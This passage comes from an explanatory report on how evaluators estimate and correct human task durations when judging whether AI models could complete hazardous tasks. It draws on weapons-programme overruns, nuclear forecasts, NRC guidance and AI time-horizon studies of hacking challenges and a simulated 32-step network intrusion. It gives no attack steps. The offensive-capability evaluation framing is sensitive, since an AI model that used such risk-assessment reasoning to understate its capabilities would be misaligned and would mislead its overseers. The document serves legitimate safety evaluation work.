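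The actual overruns were probably larger than the average suggests. A squadron may have its new aircraft for some time before it can fight with them, so the date a weapon becomes operational is uncertain, and Marshall and Meckling chose dates that kept the errors as small as they reasonably could. The average also leaves out any cancelled programmes, because a system that never entered service has no overrun ratio. None of the ten programmes received less development funding than its planners had originally expected, so lack of money does not explain the delays.

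Marshall and Meckling blame much of the optimism on incentives. Contractors wanted the armed forces to accept their proposals, the armed forces wanted support from the Defense Department and Congress, and contractors faced little penalty for overpromising. Designs also changed during development because of technical trouble or because the customer wanted something new. When a system ran into trouble, managers usually accepted delays or higher costs rather than lower the required performance.

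These pressures matter less for a hazardous task, but technical surprises can still make the estimate wrong. Marshall and Meckling report that time forecasts were less accurate for more ambitious projects, though they give figures only for production costs. On average, systems that needed a small technical advance cost 1.3 to 1.4 times the early estimate, while those that needed a large one cost 3.4 to 5.0 times the estimate. A step that nobody on an expert panel has ever performed is probably more like the ambitious projects.

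Peck and Scherer (1962), in *The Weapons Acquisition Process*, studied 12 weapons programmes and 7 commercial developments in detail. According to Williamson (2014), in *A Systems Estimation Approach to Cost, Schedule, and Quantity Outcomes*, they found a correlation of 0.57 between delays and cost overruns in weapons programmes. This suggests that the same difficulties made programmes both late and expensive. If managers had usually spent extra money to save time, late programmes would have tended to be cheaper. Williamson also quotes a 1990 study that found no relationship between delays and overruns, which makes the link less certain.

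Later American programmes kept closer to their schedules. *System Acquisition Strategies* (Perry, Smith and colleagues, 1971) reports an average slip of about 15% for programmes of the 1960s. *Acquisition Policy Effectiveness* (Dews, Smith and colleagues) reports just over 10% in a survey of 32 systems from the 1970s. Williamson analysed a larger set of programmes that had reported to Congress by 1994.

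| Programmes | Average overrun ratio |
|---|---|
| Marshall and Meckling, 10 systems | 1.5 |
| Perry and colleagues, 1960s | About 1.15 |
| Dews and colleagues, 1970s | Just over 1.1 |
| Williamson, 108 programmes with schedule data | 1.18 |

In Williamson's data, 60% of programmes finished late, 32% on time and 8% early. The median overrun was 8%, but the worst programme took 2.5 times as long as planned, as did the worst of Marshall and Meckling's ten. More than half of the programmes in Williamson's full sample had no usable schedule data.

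Better forecasting is only one possible reason for the improvement. Marshall and Meckling used early forecasts, while Williamson measured from formal baselines, which planners set at fixed stages of a programme. Harman and Henrichsen (1970) also found, in *A Methodology for Cost Factor Comparison and Prediction*, that 1960s programmes were typically shorter and less ambitious than 1950s programmes. For programmes of equal length and difficulty, costs overran by about the same proportion in both decades. If the same was true of time, planners had learned to choose easier projects but had not become better at predicting hard ones.

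### Forecasts of other countries' bombs

Intelligence analysts estimating a rival's progress are in a similar position to someone assessing a hazardous task. They cannot watch the work or ask anyone to repeat it, and they have no plan of their own to defend.

The most famous case is the first Soviet atomic bomb. Vince Houghton's 2014 article for War on the Rocks, *(W)Archives*, describes American forecasts from around the end of the Second World War. US intelligence agencies thought 1953 was the most probable date. Leslie Groves, who had directed the Manhattan Project, predicted it would take 20 years. President Truman thought the Soviet Union would never build one.

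The Soviet test took place in August 1949. The agencies had predicted a date 8 years after the end of the war, but the test came after 4, an overrun ratio of 0.5. The ratio for Groves's forecast is 0.2. These ratios depend on the starting date. An analyst who still expected the bomb in mid-1953 when asked in mid-1948 would have estimated 5 years, when the actual wait was just over 1.

Groves knew more than almost anyone about how long such a project takes, yet his forecast was the least accurate of those that gave a date. The Manhattan Project had taken about three years, so using it as an analogue would have given a better forecast than any of these. Analysts had good reasons to add time, since the war had devastated much of the Soviet Union, but Soviet scientists knew that a bomb was possible, and spies inside the Manhattan Project had sent them secret information about how to build it.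 In terms of a task specification, the forecasters were wrong about the performer and the help it had.

Houghton's explanation in a later book, as Jackson summarises it in *Book Review Roundtable*, is that American intelligence on the German bomb programme worked well under Groves's central control, but the effort against the Soviet Union was much less centralised. If Houghton is right, the analysts lacked evidence, so a better method of turning evidence into a date would not have helped much.

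Later American errors have often gone the other way. Koch, in *Weapons grade*, describes research by the political scientist Alexander Montgomery, who sees the mistaken belief in 2003 that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction as part of a decades-old pattern of overestimating nuclear threats. *Misunderestimation* (2006), a conference paper on American predictions of nuclear programmes, however, found that the United States had overestimated the progress of some countries and underestimated that of others. Estimates of Iraq alone have erred in both directions, since inspectors found after the Gulf War of 1991 that its nuclear programme was far more advanced than Western governments had realised.

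Analysts who overestimate a country's progress towards a bomb underestimate how long the work will take, so the overrun ratio is above 1. The Americans underestimated the Soviet Union's progress, so their estimated duration was too long.

Forecasters have expected bombs too soon partly because a country's technical ability is easier to judge than its intentions. Sweden could probably have built a bomb in the 1960s but gave up its programme. A forecast based on how long the work would take Swedish engineers might have been quite accurate about the working time and still have predicted a bomb that was never built. An assessor can learn almost nothing from such a case about whether the technical estimate was right. Even where a country did test a bomb, its leaders may have paused the work, cut its funding or made it a priority, all of which change the date but not the difficulty of the work.

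Estimates have also continued to run too long. Good Authority, a politics website, cites a New York Times report that President Trump was told his administration would have at least four years to slow or stop North Korea's development of a nuclear missile able to hit an American city. North Korea tested missiles with roughly the necessary range in his first year in office, though it was less clear whether they could deliver a working warhead. The estimate missed by three years if range alone counts as the end point, but may have missed by less if the missile must also deliver a working warhead.

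### The IAEA's conversion times

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear sites, uses official estimates of "conversion time", the time a country would need to turn a given type of nuclear material into the metal parts of a weapon. The agency adopted these estimates in the 1970s with help from an advisory group of experts from member states. They range from about a week to about a year, depending on the material.

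The IAEA uses these estimates to decide how quickly its inspectors need to detect missing material. Shorter conversion times require faster detection, and the targets range from one month to one year. Overestimating the conversion time is the dangerous error here, because a country could finish the work before anyone noticed the loss.

The IAEA's conversion times assume that the facilities already exist, the staff have tested their procedures and the rest of the weapon is ready. They also exclude the time needed to move the material and assemble the weapon. These choices make sense for planning inspections, but the figures would be far too short for a newcomer. The physicists in the Nth Country Experiment spent about three person-years on a design alone, and conversion time starts after all such work is finished.

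Nobody has published a check of these figures against measured times, and the IAEA's glossary presents them as estimates. Countries that have built weapons know how long the work took, but they keep most of those records secret. Inspections cannot provide the missing times because they are meant to deter the work or catch it early. The figures have lasted for decades mainly because inspectors need some deadline, which is a good reason to use an estimate but does not make it more accurate.

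### Two sets of labels for hacking tasks

There is a better chance of comparing estimates with measured times for intrusion work. In a July 2025 study, Peters applied METR's method to 552 tasks from five sets. He needed a human time for every task, but he had times recorded in competition for only one set.

| Task set | Tasks | Human times | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| CyBashBench (short terminal commands) | 200 | 1 to 30 seconds | A few tasks completed by hand, the rest estimated |
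| NL2Bash (turning requests into commands) | 162 | 4 seconds to 4 minutes | Estimated with AI assistance |
| InterCode-CTF (beginners' hacking challenges) | 100 | 10 seconds to 10 minutes | Estimated with AI assistance, using easy Cybench tasks as references |
| NYU CTF (university hacking challenges) | 50 | 2 minutes to 6 hours | Estimated with AI assistance, using Cybench tasks as references |
| Cybench (international competitions) | 40 | 2 minutes to 25 hours | Mostly first-blood times |

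To estimate the times, Peters judged a few tasks himself, asked Claude Opus 4 to label some more, reviewed its answers and repeated the process. He is a software engineer, not a security specialist, and he acknowledges that he relied more on AI as tasks became longer and more complex. He had hoped to use submission times from old competitions, but most of their websites were gone or inaccessible, and the creators of the task sets did not reply to him.

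Peters found that the best models of mid-2025 had a 50% horizon of 6 minutes, about a tenth of METR's figure for software. Only Cybench and NYU CTF had tasks longer than 10 minutes, and together they made up 90 of the 552 tasks. The times for all tasks above that length therefore depended on the fastest teams' times or on estimates based on them. Peters thinks this dependence could account for a large part of the gap with METR, although models may also be worse at hacking, where one wrong step can ruin an attack without giving any useful feedback.

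METR's curve depends only on human time divided by the horizon, so if every estimate of human time is too short by a factor of three, the horizon is too short by a factor of three as well. The doubling time does not change, because every model's horizon is wrong by the same factor.

A uniform error does no harm if the assessor estimates the hazardous task by the same standard. But comparing a typical professional's time on that task with a time horizon based on the fastest teams makes the model look safer than it is.

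Peters later described plans for a better study with Jack Payne. They would add tasks based on real software flaws, run each model several times and pay a security expert to estimate the human times. Where possible, they would compare these estimates with first-blood times. Peters explains in *3 months career transition into AI safety research software engineering* that the extended study came from Lyptus Research, an Australian non-profit that grew out of Peters's work. By then the plan had grown from one expert to ten practitioners.

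The new study used 291 tasks and put the horizon at about 3 hours for GPT-5.3 Codex and Claude Opus 4.6, according to The Decoder. That is 30 times the horizon in Peters's first study. A reader who saw only these two figures might conclude that AI models had improved thirtyfold at hacking in less than a year.

Most of that increase probably has causes other than progress in the models. The newer models came out in February 2026, eight to ten months after the best models in the first study. Peters found that horizons doubled about every 5 months, and Lyptus found a doubling time of 5.7 months since 2024. At those rates, eight to ten months of progress would lengthen a horizon by a factor of 2.6 to 4. The remaining factor of roughly 7 to 11 would come from changes in the human times, the tasks and how the researchers tested the models.

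Testing conditions could explain much of the rest. Peters allowed the models only 15 to 25 actions and one attempt on each hacking challenge. In the Lyptus study, raising GPT-5.3 Codex's budget from two million to ten million tokens (the units of text a model processes) lengthened its horizon from 3.1 hours to 10.5. If the difference in budget between the two studies had a similar effect, new human times and new tasks would account for a factor of only two to three. That is roughly the expected gap between the fastest teams and a typical successful team, but this is weak evidence because the effect of the budget is a guess.

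Lyptus put the horizon of GPT-2, a model from 2019, at 30 seconds. Running Peters's trend back to 2019 gives less than a tenth of a second, which is shorter than any task he used. The gap between the studies is several hundred times for GPT-2 but about ten times for recent models, so no uniform correction can explain it. The two studies must have treated very short tasks differently, and this affected the long-run trend as well as the level of the estimates. Lyptus's doubling time since 2019 is 9.8 months, almost twice Peters's.

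To isolate the effect of relabelling, a researcher could compare the two studies' human times for each task they share. Better still, they could keep Peters's original successes and failures, replace only the human times and refit the curve, so that any change in a model's horizon would come from the new times alone. The same exercise would show whether his AI-assisted estimates were too short mainly for the long tasks, as tests of language models on software suggest they might be.

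Some of the study's human times are very likely estimates, even though ten professionals took part. Even if each of the 291 tasks had needed only one attempt, the professionals would have had to complete about 29 each, including the ones that take many hours. Some of the measured times probably come from just one person each. Before the study, Lyptus Research's *Cybersecurity Experts, AI Time-Horizons* invited professionals to contribute "real-world time data" by working on tasks that matched their skills. The times therefore describe a specialist in each kind of work, who may be a good deal faster than a professional with general experience.

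Peters argues that horizons are useful because policymakers can easily understand statements such as "current models can sustain a 6-minute offensive task half the time". They can, but the 6-minute figure sounds like a measurement when it rests mostly on one engineer's estimates. If the human times had been three times as long, a policymaker would have drawn quite different conclusions from the same model results.

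### AISI's 20-hour estimate

AISI estimates that an expert would need about 20 hours to complete its 32-step attack on a simulated company network. This figure is widely quoted, and anyone who quotes it should say that it is AISI's estimate and explain how AISI reached it. The average of 37 or 38 minutes per step could be reasonable, but much depends on whether the estimator was thinking of someone who already knew the way through the network.

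A designer who adds up the time for each of the 32 steps may include only the steps that work. An outsider also has to search for the next step and will sometimes spend hours on a machine that doesn't help them advance. Nobody knows whether unfamiliarity slows people as much on a simulated network as it slowed METR's contractors, but even a threefold slowdown would turn 20 hours into 60.

Adding up typical step times can also underestimate the total. Suppose each step typically takes 37.5 minutes and varies by as much as METR's averages imply. If delays on different steps are unrelated, a few slow steps will usually lengthen the attack, and the typical total will be nearly 25 hours. If times vary because some people are slower at everything, the typical total will remain 20 hours. The truth is probably in between, so this error matters much less than whether the performer knows the route.

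AISI could settle most of these questions by timing several experts who have never seen the network. Each expert would need at least a few working days, and some would probably not finish. Until those times exist, it is safer to say that a successful model completed a 32-step attack on an undefended network than that it completed a 20-hour task, because the 20 hours is an estimate that readers may mistake for part of the result.

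### Why the errors go in both directions

Weapons planners were too optimistic more often than not, and the early forecasts that Marshall and Meckling studied had an average overrun ratio of 1.5. American forecasts of the Soviet bomb erred the other way, with ratios of 0.5 or less. Averaging the two would give a ratio close to 1 and wrongly suggest that estimates for weapons work are usually about right.

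The difference partly reflects who made the estimates. The planners wanted approval for their own projects, which gave them a reason to promise early dates. Groves and the intelligence agencies knew little about the rival they were judging, and they appear to have underestimated its abilities. Outsiders can also estimate too short a time, as they did when they expected Iraq to have weapons in 2003 and it had none. An outsider's error seems to depend more on what they already believe about the performer than on being an outsider. Someone who thinks of terrorists as amateurs will probably give a long estimate for a weapons step, and someone who has just read about a sophisticated attack may give a short one.

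Many of the historical errors are hard to interpret because the goals changed. The weapon that entered service was often not the one originally planned, and a country's leaders could change their minds about whether they wanted a bomb. In both cases, the estimate and the outcome describe different tasks. Hacking challenges avoid this problem because the flag stays the same, but the time a human takes can still vary severalfold depending on who attempts the challenge.

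True measurements are also very few. Marshall and Meckling had ten, and the Soviet bomb is one case however many people tried to predict it. The larger set of American weapons programmes contains 108, but those are schedules for thousands of people over several years, and nobody can divide them into the hours one expert would need for one step. The best-documented hacking times are those of competition winners.

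Evaluators could get better evidence for intrusion work at little extra cost. Whenever they pay professionals to attempt a sandboxed task, they can first ask for two estimates, one from the person about to do it and one from an expert who will only read the specification. Assessors of hazardous tasks have to rely on the second kind of estimate. Pairs of estimates from fifty attempts, including those that ran out of time, would be better evidence of its likely error than all the weapons schedules and bomb forecasts together.

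## Correcting an estimate and using it in a risk judgement

Once evaluators have estimated and timed some sandboxed tasks, an assessor can use the overrun ratios to correct an estimate for a hazardous task. The assessor then compares the corrected duration with a model's time horizon, which may also be inaccurate.

### Turning overrun ratios into a correction

The hypothetical panel put the power-station task at 34 hours after discussion. Suppose it had also estimated eight sandboxed tasks at between 8 and 40 hours each, and evaluators then timed professionals on all eight. The overrun ratios were 0.7, 0.9, 1.2, 1.4, 1.6, 1.9, 2.5 and 3.2. Their geometric mean is 1.5, so the corrected estimate is 34 × 1.5, or 51 hours.

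Because overrun ratios change with length, the timed tasks should have estimated durations similar to the hazardous task's.

The ratios also give a range for the corrected estimate:

range = estimate × e^(m ± t × s × √(1 + 1/n))

Here m is the mean of the logarithms of the ratios (0.41), s is their standard deviation (0.51) and n is the number of tasks. The multiplier t comes from a standard statistical table and is about 1.9 for a 90% range from eight tasks. The 1 under the square root allows for variation between individual tasks, and the 1/n allows for uncertainty in the average. The resulting range is 18 to 141 hours. The correction raised the central estimate by half, but the top of the range is almost eight times the bottom.

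The assessor should still use a sandboxed task that nobody finished, because leaving it out would make the correction too small. If the panel estimated 10 hours for a task and nobody finished it within 24 hours, its overrun ratio is at least 2.4.

### When to widen the range and leave the centre alone

With few timed tasks, even the direction of the bias may be unclear. Suppose the panel had only four such tasks, with ratios of 0.6, 1.1, 1.8 and 2.6. The geometric mean is 1.3, but its 90% confidence interval runs from 0.6 to 2.8. Multiplying by 1.3 would treat a difference that may be due to chance as a known bias.

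The assessor can instead keep 34 hours as the centre and measure how far the four ratios typically lie from 1. On a logarithmic scale, the root-mean-square distance is 0.62. Multiplying this by 2.1, the t value for four ratios measured from a fixed centre, gives a factor of 3.7 either way, or a range of 9 to 127 hours. With this method, any real bias in the ratios widens the range.

The confidence interval for the geometric mean of the eight ratios was 1.1 to 2.1. This is good enough evidence of underestimation to raise the central estimate, though not by a precise amount.

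The assessor should also keep the central estimate unchanged when the ratios come from a different kind of work. American weapons planners and those who forecast the Soviet bomb erred in opposite directions. Their errors do not show whether a panel's estimate for a laboratory step will be too high or too low, but they are good reasons for a wide range.

An assessor can also correct for the same problem twice. Suppose the sandboxed tasks overran because the experts forgot to include time for reading instructions, and the assessor has since told them to include it. The old ratio of 1.5 is then too large for their new estimate. The assessor should retest the panel with the new wording or, if that is impossible, widen the range.

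### The extra time nuclear regulators look for

Nuclear regulators have faced a similar problem. After a fire at a power station, staff may have to leave the control room and work valves or electrical breakers by hand. They can rehearse this, but nobody will set a real fire to time them. *Demonstrating the Feasibility and Reliability of Operator Manual Actions* (NUREG-1852), published by the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission in 2007, distinguishes between an action that is feasible, because a crew has completed it within the time available, and one that is reliable, because different crews could do so repeatedly under varying conditions.

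To show that an action is reliable, a plant needs time to spare beyond the rehearsed time. The extra time allows for three things:

- The rehearsal may leave out smoke, noise, water on the floor, breathing equipment or a stuck valve.
- Fires and plant conditions vary.
- Crews differ in strength, memory, teamwork and how they react to danger.

In 2004 the NRC asked six experts how much extra time would be enough. A search had found no data they could use directly, so they worked through four scenarios with assumed rehearsal times. They privately estimated how much time to add and then discussed their reasons.

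| Scenario | Assumed rehearsal time | Time with additions, as a multiple |
|---|---|---|
| Pull fuses to stop relief valves opening | 9 minutes | 2.0 to 3.0 after discussion |
| Pull fuses after the valves have opened | 4.5 minutes | 2.1 to 6.6, first estimates only |
| Switch to a second cooling system | 24 minutes | 1.2 to 1.9 |
| The same, with three valves wrongly closed | 32 minutes | 1.4 to 1.9 |

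In the first scenario, the experts initially proposed adding between 1 and 30 minutes, and discussion narrowed the range to between 9 and 18. They eventually recommended a factor of at least 2 for all such actions, so a plant would need at least 60 minutes available for an action that took 30 in rehearsal. The totals in the last two scenarios were all below a factor of 2, but the experts also wanted to leave time for staff to notice and correct mistakes.

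The NRC later dropped the rule it had wanted this figure for. It kept the panel's work as an appendix, with a warning that plants need not always show a factor of 2 and may justify their extra time in other ways. *Post-Fire Safe Shutdown Operator Manual Actions*, one plant's own evaluation, applies the guidance to that plant's procedures.

The factor of 2 allows for the difference between a rehearsal and a real fire, but it does not correct for error in an estimate that nobody has rehearsed. The NRC panel heard of a complex action that someone had estimated at 30 minutes but that took nearly 90 in a fairly realistic demonstration. An assessor who starts from an expert's estimate of a hazardous task needs to consider both sources of error, though an expert who imagined the real conditions may already have allowed for the difference between a rehearsal and the real event.

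Doubling also protects less well when people's times vary a lot. The NRC's panel discussed a failure probability of about 1% as an example of what the margin should achieve. If times are lognormal and the rehearsal took a typical time, doubling achieves that 1% only when at least about two-thirds of crews finish within a factor of 1.35 of the typical time. Trained operators pulling fuses may be that consistent. With the variation implied by METR's averages, about 15% of people would still need more than double the typical time.

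Copying the NRC's factor into an assessment of AI could be dangerous. Assuming that staff will be slow makes a nuclear plant safer, but doubling the estimated duration of a hazardous task makes the task look harder for an AI model, which lowers the apparent risk.

### How bias enters the comparison twice

To judge whether a model could do a hazardous task, the assessor compares its 50% horizon, H, with the task's duration, D. If the durations in the benchmark were too short, H is too short by the same factor. An overrun ratio for D changes the comparison in the other direction:

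true H/D = stated H/D × (benchmark overrun ratio / hazardous task's overrun ratio)

Suppose the stated horizon is 10 hours and the stated duration is 12. The task is longer than the horizon, which an assessor might find reassuring. If the benchmark's overrun ratio is 1.5 and the hazardous task's is 0.8, the true horizon is 15 hours and the true duration is 9.6. For a success curve with a slope of 1, the model's chance of success rises from 45% to 61%. (A 45% chance was hardly safe to begin with.)

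Neither error would be large in ordinary work, but together they change H/D by a factor of 1.5/0.8, or almost 1.9, which is 0.91 of a doubling. If horizons double every four months, the stated figures describe a model about 3.6 months behind the real one. This conversion depends on the doubling time, which is uncertain. AISI estimated a doubling time for cyber tasks of 8 months in November 2025 and 4.7 months the following February, which would make the same error equivalent to 7.3 or 4.3 months of progress.

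Equal biases cancel in the ratio H/D. If both overrun ratios were 1.5, the true values would be 15 and 18 hours, and H/D would still be 0.83. This is a good reason to have the same people estimate the hazardous task and the untimed benchmark tasks, using the same instructions.

The biases will not cancel if evaluators timed the benchmark tasks but estimated the hazardous one. Fithian reports that 29% of the 228 tasks in METR's suite have an expert's estimate instead of a measured time, and the share is much higher among the long tasks. A bias in expert estimates will therefore largely cancel for a model with a horizon of many hours, but hardly at all for one with a horizon of 20 minutes. The assessor should check how many of the tasks near the model's horizon have measured times.

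Errors in the time estimates for only the long tasks would also distort the trend. Suppose the stated horizon rose from 1 hour to 10 over 14 months, a doubling time of 4.2 months. If the first figure was right but the second should have been 15 hours, the true doubling time was 3.6 months. In its January note, METR argues that such errors would not affect its long-run trend much, because its tasks differ in length by a factor of about 10,000. METR also relays a warning from a colleague, Tom Cunningham, that misjudging the long tasks could distort the apparent speed-up in progress in 2025.

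H also has sampling error. METR estimated Claude Opus 4.5's horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. That uncertainty is larger than the combined bias in the example, so the comparison remains imprecise even after correcting for bias.

### Random error and the 80% horizon

Random errors in benchmark durations, too long for some tasks and too short for others, leave the 50% horizon roughly where it was but flatten the success curve, because tasks labelled as 5 hours include some that really take 2 hours and some that take 12.

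The size of the effect is easy to calculate if the success curve follows a cumulative normal curve and the benchmark's task lengths are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale. Suppose the true curve has a spread (standard deviation) of 2 doublings, and the errors in the labels have a spread of 1.5 doublings, so that about two-thirds of labels are within a factor of 2.8 of the truth. The spreads combine as squares:

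apparent spread = √(2² + 1.5²) = 2.5 doublings

80% horizon = H × 2^(−0.84 × spread)

The 0.84 is the number of standard deviations below H at which a normal curve gives an 80% chance of success. For a model with a 50% horizon of 10 hours, the true 80% horizon is 3.1 hours, but the noisy labels give 2.3 hours, about 25% too short. An assessor who relies on the 80% horizon would therefore underestimate how long a task the model can do reliably.

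The assumption that task lengths are evenly spread matters a great deal. Suppose instead that they follow a bell curve centred on 1 hour with a spread of 3 doublings. Long tasks are then rare, and many tasks labelled as long are actually shorter. A model with a true 50% horizon of 10 hours would appear to have a horizon of about 18 hours. METR found that adding independent noise to its human times had little effect on its results, which fits the evenly spread case. A model with a horizon near the upper end of a task suite is closer to the bell-curve case.

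Another weakness of the 80% horizon is that METR does not estimate it separately from the 50% one, because METR fits only two numbers for each model. If a model gets better at tasks it usually fails, the fitted curve becomes flatter, and the model's 80% horizon can fall.

Random error in the estimate of the hazardous task's duration also matters. On the true curve, which has a spread of 2 doublings, a model with a 10-hour horizon has a 5% chance of completing a 100-hour task. If the 100 hours is an estimate with an error of 1.5 doublings, the chance rises to 9%, because the task may be much shorter. The apparent curve, with its spread of 2.5 doublings, already gives 9%. An assessor should therefore use the apparent curve unadjusted when the hazardous task's estimate is about as noisy as the benchmark's labels. Widening the curve again would count the error twice and give 13%.

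Some published curves of AI success against task length are very flat. Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026), in *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, had experienced workers judge AI output on thousands of text-based work tasks and report how long each task takes. A tenfold increase in that time lowered the predicted chance of acceptable work by only 6.6 percentage points from an average of 60%. Because the times were reported rather than measured, random error probably flattened the curve somewhat. If task lengths were evenly spread, error could explain all of the flatness only if it were implausibly large, about 20 doublings, or a factor of a million. Most of the tasks took between 1 and 10 hours, and in such a narrow range the same error flattens the curve more, so a smaller one would be enough. But the kind of work and the way people judged it probably account for much of the difference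 from METR's steeper curves.

An assessor can also learn little from the shape of a success curve about how a model's risk of failure changes during a task. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) explains that a curve drawn across many tasks can't separate these changes from differences between tasks. An assessor should not conclude from a flat curve that a model that hasn't failed in the first few hours of an attack will probably finish it.

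### Which direction of error is dangerous

Which error is dangerous depends on the quantity and on what the assessor uses it for.

| Quantity | Error that makes the risk look too small |
|---|---|
| Durations in the benchmark | Too short |
| The model's horizon | Too short |
| Hazardous task's duration, compared with a horizon | Too long |
| Hazardous task's duration, used to count the hours AI would save | Too short |
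| Time defenders have to respond | Too long |

The word "conservative" is ambiguous unless the assessor names the quantity and the direction. The NRC's guidance uses it for both a short estimate of the time available before damage occurs and a long estimate of the time staff need, but the meaning is clear because the guidance names the quantity each time. "A conservative estimate of 12 hours" for a hazardous task could mean that the task probably takes at least 12 hours or at most 12 hours. "12 hours, a low estimate chosen to avoid understating the AI's chance of success" is clearer.

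Combining several cautious choices can also produce an extreme result. Suppose H and D each have a 90% range of a factor of 3 either way. Using the highest H with the lowest D raises H/D by a factor of 9. If the errors are independent and lognormal, the 90% range for H/D is a factor of 4.7 either way. An assessor who wants to show the worst case can use 9, but should say how unlikely it is.

### Combining a stand-in, analogues and a panel

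Suppose the assessor also has a stand-in time for the power-station task, to combine with the estimates from the analogues and the panel. The stand-in time is 17 hours, the typical time several professionals took to learn a training copy of one controller using translated manuals.

| Method | Before correction | Correction | Corrected estimate | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stand-in | 17 hours | None, since the testers used translated manuals | 17 hours | 9 to 34 hours |
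| Analogues | 23 hours | × 1.25 for translated manuals | 29 hours | 10 to 87 hours |
| Panel | 34 hours | × 1.5 for past overruns | 51 hours | 18 to 141 hours |

The range for the stand-in is an invented factor of 2 either way. The range for the analogues is a factor of 3, roughly how far off the method was when the assessor tested it on two of the timed tasks.

The highest estimate is three times the lowest, but three sound methods with errors of this size would often differ by that much. The ranges also overlap between 18 and 34 hours.

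A common formula gives more weight to estimates with narrower ranges and assumes that their errors are independent. Here it gives 25 hours, with a range of 15 to 42. That range is too narrow and excludes the panel's central estimate. The errors are unlikely to be independent, because the same specialists may have scored the analogues and sat on the panel, and all three estimates depend on the same task specification.

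Averaging the three distributions with equal weights is safer and keeps their disagreement visible. The median is then about 27 hours, and the 90% range is about 10 to 104 hours.

Before settling for that, the assessor should look for a reason, starting with whether the three methods covered the same work. Suppose the professionals learned one controller, while the real station has several that affect one another, and specialists think learning one is about 60% of the work. The stand-in's estimate then rises to 17/0.6, or 28 hours. The three estimates are now 28, 29 and 51 hours, and averaging the distributions gives a median of about 34 hours and a range of 13 to 105. The specialists' 60% is also a guess, so strictly the stand-in's range should be wider.

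If the remaining gap has no clear cause, the assessor should stop correcting the estimates. Each correction needs a reason that would have been convincing before anyone saw the other estimates. Deciding now that the panel's correction of 1.5 was too large would bring its estimate back to 34 hours and make all three agree, but an assessor can always produce agreement by continuing to adjust the numbers, so it would be worthless as evidence.

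It also helps to check whether the disagreement changes the decision. For a model with a horizon of 10 hours and a slope of 1, the original estimates of 17, 29 and 51 hours imply chances of success of 37%, 26% and 16%. If the organisation requires stronger safeguards above 10%, all three estimates lead to the same decision. If its threshold is 25%, they lead to different decisions, and the assessor should pay for more timed tasks or report that the evidence is inconclusive.

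These percentages mostly describe uncertainty about the particular task. Fithian found that when the same AI attempted the same METR task several times, it succeeded every time or failed every time in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% if the attempts had been independent. With independent attempts, a 26% chance of success on one attempt would become a 59% chance of at least one success in three. The real chance is probably lower, because a model that fails a task once is likely to fail it again.

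### A reviewer's checklist

A reviewer of somebody else's estimate can start by recalculating the model's chance of success twice, once with the duration halved and once with it doubled. If either result changes the decision, the estimate needs close inspection.

| What to check | Sign of a bad estimate |
|---|---|
| Does the specification name the performer, the tools, the end point and what counts as working time? | "An expert would need 12 hours", with no further details |
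| Did anyone time a person on the task or a version of it? | The report calls an estimated duration a measurement |
| What did the stand-in or the analogues leave out? | A precise time for the easy part of the task |
| How many analogues did the assessor consider, and who chose them? | One analogue, chosen by someone who already had an answer in mind |
| Has the same method predicted measured times for tasks of similar length? | The only evidence of accuracy is that the experts agreed |
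| Do the overrun ratios include tasks that nobody finished? | The correction uses only successful attempts |
| Does the evidence show the direction of the bias? | A correction borrowed from a different kind of work |
| Does the range cover past errors and the disagreement between methods? | A single number, or a range narrower than the gap between two sound estimates |
| Do the benchmark and the hazardous task use the same kind of human time? | The horizon uses the fastest teams and the task uses a typical professional |
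| How many tasks near the model's horizon have measured times? | The assessor corrected the task's duration but ignored the benchmark's |
| Does "conservative" name a quantity and a direction? | A safety margin that makes the hazardous task longer |
| Did the assessor choose each correction before comparing the estimates? | Every adjustment brings the estimates closer together |
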